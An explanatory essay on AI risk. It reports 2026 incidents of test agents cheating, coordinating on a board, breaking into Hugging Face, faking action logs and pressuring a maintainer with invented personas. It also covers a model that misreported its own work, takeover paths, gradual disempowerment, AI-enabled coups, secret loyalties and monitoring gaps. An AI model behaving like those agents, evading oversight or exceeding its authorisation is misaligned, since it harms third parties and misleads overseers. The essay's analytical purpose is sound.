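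OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. The test makers estimated that about 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat, and some came across traces of other agents. About 1,200 agents ended up on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

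The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so mostly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the answers, but their notes show that they expected the scorer to check how each agent had got its answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

The incident fits the argument about unintended aims well. The agents had instructions to use a particular method, and they discussed this limit at length while working to get around it. The incident also shows why power is useful even for a small aim, since an agent trying only to pass a test benefited from other people's passwords and servers. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them apparently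 small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer rather than people, although people would read the same records.

The agents' cooperation matters most for Karnofsky's argument. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents with little left to lose. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, though their notes show they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. The version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

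An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, the cooperation was a side effect of useful training, and OpenAI might be able to train it away. It would still mean that AIs can form a large group against their developer's wishes without anyone planning it, a possibility Karnofsky had to assume.

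### Other warnings from 2026

Something similar happened elsewhere within weeks, so the problem may not be limited to one company's mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

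Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This isn't a reliable rate of misbehaviour, even for that test, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had also deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access, so no agent had to escape from anything. AISI isn't yet sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

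Impossible tasks explain only part of the behaviour. In some runs, AISI's poor setup led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. But in other runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed for a proper solution. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar attempts on the same day.

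The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The name fits because a genie grants the wish and ignores everything the wisher took for granted. It also suggests a milder reading of these incidents, in which the agents were trying much too hard to do what people had asked, rather than rebelling. That reading may well be right, but it's only partly comforting, because in Christiano's terms, an agent that knows its operator would object and carries on anyway isn't trying to do what the operator wants, even if the operator set the task.

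In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which customers want an agent that pushes through obstacles, but some of those obstacles are limits that people set on purpose.

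Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". This is a company's judgement of its own product, and good test results support it only to the extent that the model couldn't tell it was being tested. A low rating can also reflect a model's limited abilities rather than its good aims, in which case it is weak evidence that the model's successors will be safe.

### How far this was from a takeover

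Cotra, one of the three investigators, was alarmed by what she had seen. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She described how the rest might happen:

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that run without the company's knowledge or permission.
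2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that would find it.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to these systems, including the development of future AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which makes it possible for the group to seize power by force.

Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within six months, which isn't a prediction of a takeover in that time. Her "50% of the way" compared the scale of the incident, the cooperation, the ambition and the deceptiveness with what people had seen before, and isn't a probability. Nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are, and overcoming the world's armies may be far harder than everything before it. The last two steps also depend on what people decide to hand over, so constrained deployment and coordination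 could still prevent them.

The July agents were far from gaining lasting control. They were trying to pass a test, made little effort to hide from people, and ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. METR had earlier reached a similar conclusion about the agents of February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, those agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

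A group of AIs may pose a long-term threat even if none of its members has a long-term aim. No agent in July appears to have had one, but their projects continued after individual agents had finished because new agents read the board and took over the work. A group could therefore pursue an aim for much longer than any of its members would, at least while somebody keeps starting new agents that can find the old messages.

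### Can people correct their mistakes?

There is a good case for optimism, because most AI systems do what people ask most of the time. The vast majority of AISI's runs went as intended even with the safety filters off, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. When agents did misbehave, ordinary precautions such as a careful volunteer and a locked account prevented the most serious harm. Developers also learn from failures. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that its tests can find a problem before release.

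Alignment methods could also improve much faster than they do now. Karnofsky told Wiblin that once AI reaches roughly human level, huge numbers of copies could work on alignment and might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research in a few months. He dislikes relying on this because it means asking untrusted AIs to make themselves trustworthy, but he thinks it could work. Safe AIs might then outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. On this view, alignment never has to be perfect, as long as each generation of AI is reliable enough to help people check the next one and people survive their mistakes long enough to fix them.

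This is a reasonable hope, but "most of the time" is less reassuring as the number of copies grows. If one copy in 100,000 went wrong, a population of 300 million would contain 3,000 bad copies, more than twice as many as used the message board. Failures may also be linked. The 1,200 agents were a small fraction of those OpenAI launched, but among those already on the board when the attack began, joining in was normal. And a newer model can behave worse than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, even at a company that is trying to improve.

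Before people can correct a mistake, they also have to understand it. The July records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which in one case made its account of clearly malicious behaviour misleading. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Ryan Greenblatt, another investigator, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), he doubts that this will remain true. That is also a problem for Karnofsky's hope, because people would have to judge alignment research that they could no longer do or fully check themselves.

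The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR has called for outside researchers to investigate such causes and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove them, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until someone does this, OpenAI can make it harder for agents to reach the internet or one another, but it can't be sure the next model won't look for another way to reach them.

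Correction also has to come in time. The agents set up their message board on 8 July. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after an alarm went off on 19 July, when agents in a separate test used keys the first group had left behind to get into OpenAI's own systems. In 2026, a delay of eleven days was embarrassing but not disastrous. If AI research ran ten times faster, the same delay would allow nearly four months of progress at today's pace.

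## Could people lose control without any single winner?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if no company or country gets far ahead. This could happen even if developers fix the problem that the July agents revealed and every AI system does what its operator asks. Companies, governments and ordinary people would replace human work and judgement with AI because it was better or cheaper, until the institutions people live under no longer depended on them. This would not require an AI to seize power or anyone to plan a coup.

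### Why institutions need people

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, though it's easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

A government needs taxes from people who work, officials to carry out its decisions, and enough consent that most people obey the law without being forced. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

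The economy depends on people in a similar way. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Culture has depended on people too, because a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear too. If AI can write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful ideology might survive without healthy human followers.

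Bargaining theory shows why being needed is worth so much. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses it to test the hope that AI will always depend on what people supply. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, two sides choose the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where *u* is what each side gets from the agreement and *d* is what it would get without one. Say people and AI systems can produce 100 together but only 10 each on their own. They split the 100 equally. If the AI systems learn to produce 80 on their own, people's share falls to 15, even though the total is the same. The model gives AI systems preferences of their own, and the conflict vanishes if they are perfectly aligned. But the same arithmetic applies to a government with obedient AI bargaining with its citizens, because what counts is how well the government could manage without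 them.

### A state that lives on AI

A hypothetical country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Then AI triples output to 300, but wages fall to 15 and profits rise to 285.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 57 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by 10% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
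| Extra revenue if new power stations raise profits by 10% | 0.8 | 5.7 |

The government now has more than twice as much money and could pay everyone a comfortable income, but its financial reasons for spending have changed. Better schools used to bring in more than twice as much extra revenue as new power stations, and now they bring in less than a twelfth as much. If every worker stopped paying tax, the government would lose little of its revenue, whereas before it would have lost most of it.

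Political scientists call the kind of oil state Drago and Laine had in mind a *rentier state*. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens of such states take less part in politics because they pay little tax, while rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that got its revenue from AI could be worse, since an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and clerks. Norway shows that oil wealth needn't end a democracy that already works well, but it isn't a full test because most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes.

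Unlike oil deposits, AI profits can also be moved out of the country that wants to tax them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company runs the AI and takes its profits abroad as a licence fee. If the government can't tax the fee, 13.1% of the country's output leaves each year, and foreigners end up owning 69% of its capital. An ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing, because the company deducts the fee. A levy on AI revenue collects much more, and a tax withheld from the outgoing profits limits foreign ownership the most. These figures come from a simulation, but they suggest that many governments could lose their tax revenue from wages without gaining anything comparable to oil revenue.

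*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. American lawmakers and AI companies are already discussing taxes on AI, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which suggests that the money could also pay for regulating the industry. Such a tax would help people who lose their wages, but a government would lose revenue whenever it restrained the companies.

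Using the state to repair the economy makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a *shifted burden*. They expect other attempts to balance one institution against another to have similar problems. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising in its favour, and the resulting laws and attitudes make automation more profitable. A government could protect citizens from manipulative AI content, but only by gaining more power over what they read.

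At first, people might get richer while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford food even as the economy boomed. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they don't, people have less to lose, but those institutions are also less able to stop people's loss of influence.

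### Proxies and production webs

Paul Christiano described another slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI catastrophe probably won't match the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, which isn't always what they want. In Sam Clarke's short summary, AI systems run companies, factories and law enforcement, and most people are at first much richer than today. But training has rewarded the systems for easily measured substitutes for what people want, such as positive feedback from an operator.

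A city that trained a system to reduce reported crime might get fewer burglaries or only fewer reports, just as a company that rewards passing tests might not get working code. As such systems improved, official figures would become a less reliable guide to what was happening in the city. This is a failure of intent alignment, so better alignment methods would help with Christiano's problem. They would not solve the problem of the state that depends on AI.

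The AI researcher Andrew Critch focused on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where "multipolar" means having several powerful actors rather than one. In his main story, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too much to switch it off, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

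Critch then changed the details, but the story ended the same way each time. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off, no matter who is in front. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little, so he recommended reducing the competitive pressure instead.

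A weakness of Critch's story is that it assumes some misalignment from the start, since its companies have opaque goals left over from training. A fully automated company whose AI obeyed its shareholders would have no reason to use up their oxygen. Without misalignment, the most plausible route to the same ending is pollution, where each company profits from damage that everyone shares. That danger is real, but rich and well-informed owners would have strong reasons to stop the pollution before it killed them.

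Competition could even protect people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Stages of Survival*, considers a world where rivalry pushes the price of AI services down to their cost while people keep control of taxes and law enforcement. AI systems then couldn't accumulate capital. But he finds it hard to see how people would stay in charge of enforcement, and the story of the production web gives reason to share his doubt.

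### Would honest advisers prevent it?

If people had obedient AI, they could ask it where current trends were leading. A shareholder could ask whether a proposed change would leave her powerless, get an honest answer and, if so, vote against it. This would work even if nobody cared about humanity, because most people want to keep their own power. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, also thinks that society might deal with problems as they emerge. He thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and better decisions could increase their effective control.

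Honest advice doesn't remove the pressure to compete, though. Two shipping companies might each earn 100 while their boards approve every large deal. If one lets its AI sign deals immediately, it earns 130 and its slower rival earns 60. If both do so, each earns 90. An honest adviser would tell each board to hand over approval, because its company would earn more whatever the rival did: 130 instead of 100, or 90 instead of 60. The adviser would also tell them that both companies would be better off if neither board handed over approval.

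Two companies with good advisers could probably negotiate a contract and check that both sides kept it, but this would be much harder for thousands of companies in dozens of countries. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), governments agree to slow automation, but any country that cheats takes markets from those that comply. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

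This reply explains why people might stop making decisions, but not why they would stop benefiting from them. If the AI obeys its owners, they still receive the 90 and can decide how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. English landowners were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not be enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. But the landowners lost power to other people, and obedient AI could manage investments better than most landowners did. The argument is much stronger for people who own little, because they would depend on the state, which would have less reason to listen to them. If AI is obedient, a slow drift seems more likely to leave power with a small group of owners and officials than with machines.

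An adviser can also weaken the person who relies on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's loss as the value she could have secured alone at the start, minus the value she can expect from the actual relationship. Under the paper's assumption about how the adviser's influence builds up, growing influence reduces what she could achieve by ignoring the advice, even if her goals never change. The definition counts the benefits of good advice, so she may still be better off overall, but she would be less able to cope if the advice got worse. The model is purely theoretical and does not measure the size of the effect.

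Voters could lose influence too, though perhaps less easily than customers or employees. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. But politicians could come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that definition, the loss would not be permanent if voters could still replace the government and the government could still switch off the AI.

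People may also resist long before they reach that point. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but ignore feedback that counters it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers were, and he expects China, the European Union and the United States to follow different paths. He makes a good case that the process would be neither smooth nor uniform. However, the loom-breakers had little lasting effect, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

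Estimates of the danger differ widely. Davidson guesses that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. Neither number comes from a model. The estimates may differ partly because a slow drift that leaves a few owners in charge could count as either gradual disempowerment or concentration of power.

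Better measurements would help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in the way people already use language models. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. Such teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A company could therefore drift away from human values even with a person in every important job.

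### Does it matter who is first?

If rivals had similar AI, a careful first developer would soon face the same pressure as a careless one to hand over decisions to AI. Premise 2 of the argument would still hold, but premise 3 would fail. Who came first would then matter less than how many actors were competing and what rules they had agreed on.

A developer far ahead of everyone else could keep people in charge without being overtaken, and Mowshowitz thinks a few AI owners could agree to keep control much more easily than many could. But people would then depend on the goodwill of those few, so easing competition could make a human takeover more likely.

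Being first could also matter a great deal to governments, even without such a lead. The country where the leading companies pay tax might resemble an oil state, with plenty of money to share if its rulers chose to. A country that only rents their AI could have unemployed citizens and none of that tax revenue to support them.

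## How could a few people use obedient AI to take power?

Gradual disempowerment could leave a small group of owners and officials in charge even if none of them had planned it, but some people might seize power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, take control of a state, including an established democracy. The paper comes from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think the danger is much greater if one AI developer is far ahead of the others, but they don't assume this. They do assume AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers, so much of their argument is about systems that nobody has yet.

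### Why usurpers need helpers

Nobody can take over a country alone. In a military coup, officers need some soldiers to act and the rest to stay out of the way, and afterwards they need officials, police and companies to work for them. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time, and he needs loyal judges, legislators and civil servants to do it. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but an authoritarian state by 2020 (AXRP, episode *46*, 2025).

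People may help with a coup even if they oppose it. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Suppose an officer would lose 10 points by being on the losing side and another 4 by joining a coup, because he thinks it's wrong. If he believes the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he expects to lose 10*p* by staying loyal and 10(1 − *p*) + 4 by joining, so he joins if *p* is above 0.7. An army of officers who all dislike a coup could therefore go along with it, as long as each is convinced that the others will.

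This is why a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup. It also explains why coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

A plot that needs many helpers is also hard to keep secret. If it needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is only an 8% chance that nobody does. With five people, the chance is 77%. Even after taking power, a usurper needs people to cooperate. Davidson cites a case in Ghana where discontent with military rule was so widespread that the rulers gave way to a more democratic government.

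AI that could replace soldiers, officials and researchers would weaken all of these checks. Systems that follow orders wouldn't wait to see which side is winning before they obey, or go on strike after a takeover. Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### AI workforces loyal to a leader

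A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that put his orders first. Heads of state could do this in the armed forces or the civil service, senior military officers in the armed forces, and the head of an AI project in its laboratories. For a leader to take power this way, the AI would have to be good enough to do the work, and the institution would have to rely on it so heavily that people could no longer stop an order by refusing to carry it out. The AI would also have to obey the leader when his orders conflicted with the law.

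A democracy could allow this without anyone approving a rule that told the AI to break the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots to follow the commander-in-chief might be completely legal in the United States today.

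A leader trying to seize power wouldn't need every military AI system to be loyal. Davidson thinks 10% might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a confusing constitutional crisis. A rule that military AI should stand aside when it's unsure what is lawful could therefore help whoever acts first, even though it sounds cautious.

Armies already use a lot of AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 paper, notes that leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. But soldiers who get advice from a model can still refuse orders, so this is still far from the army in Forethought's scenario.

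### Hidden loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with open loyalties but not with hidden ones.

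Leaders of AI projects are best placed to take power this way, because they control how the systems are made. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. *AI Integrity* (2026) also lists terrorists and misaligned AI as possible culprits, but terrorists have far fewer resources and no direct access to a company's training systems.

Forethought worries that a hidden loyalty in one company's internal AI could spread beyond the company, because AI systems will help build their successors. A chief executive could have each generation make the next one loyal to him, until the army bought a system descended from them. For this to lead to a coup, the loyalty would have to survive each round of development and go undetected in every test, and the state would have to give the resulting systems real power. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build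 a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, partly because it took so much technical work. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from January 2026, argues that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

The closest public example is probably Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty as defined above, and users discovered it quickly in any case.

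A deliberate loyalty could be harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a hidden loyalty to a politician. Auditors who could only question the models failed to find it unless they already knew whom the models favoured, while checks of the training data did better. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes another experiment, in which auditors found a planted goal only if they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both results suggest that an army couldn't rely on questioning to detect a secret loyalty in a system before buying it.

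Neither experiment came close to producing a model that could help stage a coup. Lamerton and Roger's models were loyal only in narrow circumstances, whereas a model helping someone seize a state would have to recognise opportunities in many situations. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes it as an open question whether current methods could produce such a model. But it warns that training data can look harmless and still pass on unwanted traits, so checking the data may not be enough either.

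### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else, even if the army and the civil service used no AI. A head of state might use it to win elections, find legal loopholes and outmanoeuvre the courts. The head of an AI company might use it to build up industrial and eventually military strength without human workers who could raise the alarm.

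A few people could use obedient AI to take power only if they controlled the best systems of a project with a long lead over its rivals. So far, the top model has usually kept its lead for only weeks, which is fairly reassuring. But Forethought expected the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rose, and pointed out that a government could create a much longer lead by merging them into one.

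Access to the strongest models within an AI project could narrow for ordinary reasons. Employees now have access because their work requires it, and they might lose it once AI does that work. Executives could keep theirs by saying that it makes them more productive.

Safety measures can also concentrate control over powerful AI. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In 2026, the company limited access to its staff and selected outside organisations so that defenders could repair important systems first. This was sensible, but it let one company decide who could use the model to protect themselves.

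It is very uncertain how much exclusive access to AI would help a small group take power. Better AI clearly helps with finding software flaws, but nobody knows how far it could surpass a talented politician at winning allies or elections. Forethought acknowledges this uncertainty and recommends sharing such abilities widely as a precaution.

### The case of Dr Reeves

Forethought combines the three risk factors in a fictional story. In 2030, the United States government puts all leading AI development into one project and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt these systems. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power,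 Reeves uses the army's robots to take over the government.

Reeves succeeds only because several checks fail:

- The government gives one man control of the project, with no board or legislature able to restrain him.
- The project lets him replace his staff, and nobody independent reviews what he asks the AI to do.
- The AI agrees to make its successors disloyal to the state.
- Outside testers approve the new systems because nobody else has technology good enough to find the problem.
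- The armed forces depend on one supplier and can't switch its machines off.

The first of these five failures makes most of the others more likely. Reeves's authority over the project helps him get rid of the staff, and the project's monopoly makes the testers so weak. If each check had a one-in-three chance of failing, all five would therefore fail together more often than the one time in 243 expected if they were independent.

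He starts by trying to keep dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, which many people would consider a good motive, so choosing a well-meaning person to run the project wouldn't have prevented this coup.

### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought proposes different safeguards for each risk factor, though several of them help with more than one.

| Risk factor | Proposed safeguards | Main difficulty |
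|---|---|---|
| AI workforces loyal to a leader | AI that follows the law whoever gives the order; no single person in command of enough military AI for a coup | The law may be unclear in a crisis |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits of models, training data and code; several people to check every change; several suppliers for military AI | Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |
| Exclusive access | Shared access for staff, auditors and different branches of government; openness about what the AI can do and who uses it | Wider access to hacking or weapons skills could help terrorists and foreign enemies |

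These rules have to bind leaders too. Otherwise, a chief executive might demand a version of the AI without the usual restrictions, or permission to change the training process without anyone else's approval. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" controls on the training process, under which even executives don't get access automatically.

Deciding who should interpret the rules is harder. If the AI accepted every ruling of a court or committee, its members could use the AI to stage a coup themselves. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed all the powers of the government, but an AI trained to defer to the court might obey it. If the AI interpreted the law itself, it might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and recommends testing both the rules and the AI on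 a huge number of strange and controversial cases.

Having several suppliers makes hidden loyalties less dangerous because, as Forethought points out, AI systems from different projects could monitor one another. This works only if the companies have similar abilities and don't all use the same developer's AI to design their products. A single national project would remove this protection, though it might improve security and reduce racing between companies. Forethought advises against such a project unless other dangers make it necessary.

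Some safeguards would also restrict elected governments. Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall reports in *The Dictatorship Eval* that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A contract that would stop someone from seizing power can look like interference to a newly elected government, and that objection may have some merit.

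A determined leader could remove some of the safeguards. Forethought replies that he couldn't change a contract alone, and that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. It also argues that powerful people should support the safeguards now because they don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power. That is a good reason for rivals of similar strength to agree, but someone who already expects to win has little reason to.

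### Would the AI refuse?

Developers could try to train AI to refuse to help people seize power, as a good soldier would. Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 with 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian governments have done. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But all five almost always complied when the task looked routine and only the context showed that it served an authoritarian project. Developers have since released newer models, so these exact rates are out of date.

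*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026), a broader test, also found wide differences. It asked 24 models to help users gain power or take it from someone else. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from others. They refused 13.8% when the victim was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society, so they seem to respond to how many people would lose power. They also refused somewhat more often when the user was already powerful.

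These numbers don't show that most models would help with a coup. The requests were general and named no methods, and the dataset also covered ordinary ambitions at work and in business. The differences between models may matter more than the average, because someone planning a coup could choose a compliant model. Refusal rates across all the requests involving power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%.

A request to a model also doesn't always show what the work is for. Hall points out that a request to streamline content moderation could come from an ordinary government department or from a censor. More awareness of context would help, but a model that refused everything that could help a dictator would be useless to most public servants.

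Neither test shows what would happen if the head of an AI company made the request. Hall says his test can't measure what insiders could do with special access. They might retrain the model, or use a version that wasn't trained to refuse. Refusal training therefore protects better against ordinary users than against insiders, the people Forethought worries about most.

Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI model would also make partial refusal less likely. Human soldiers decide separately, so some may refuse an order even if others obey, but copies of the same model would mostly make the same decision. A usurper would have no army if the model reliably refused, but would control all of it if he could make the model obey.

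### Would staff and rivals notice?

Staff at AI companies could still expose a plot, but they now see less of the work because AI does more of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies had disclosed by November 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and by Anthropic's measure it led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

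People read very little of what these systems do. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one transcript in a million. If a leader's improper instructions were spread over a thousand transcripts that were no more likely than others to be flagged or reviewed, there would be about a 0.1% chance that a person would read any of them. The real chance should be higher, because the monitors are meant to pick out suspicious work. But someone who controlled the training process might be able to corrupt the monitors too.

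Pistillo and colleagues were writing about AI escaping human control, but the same lack of review would help a leader trying to seize power in secret. Hidden loyalties were so difficult to create in 2025 because they took a lot of human work, and that obstacle is weakening. People still set the broad direction of research and approve the most important decisions, so a chief executive couldn't yet count on going unnoticed. That may change, since the companies expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

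Rival companies could help most to prevent a takeover while they have similar technology. They can test one another's public models, but not the ones kept private. They are more likely to discover a company rapidly building a private army than a hidden loyalty in an AI model, because factories and robots take up space and use a lot of power.

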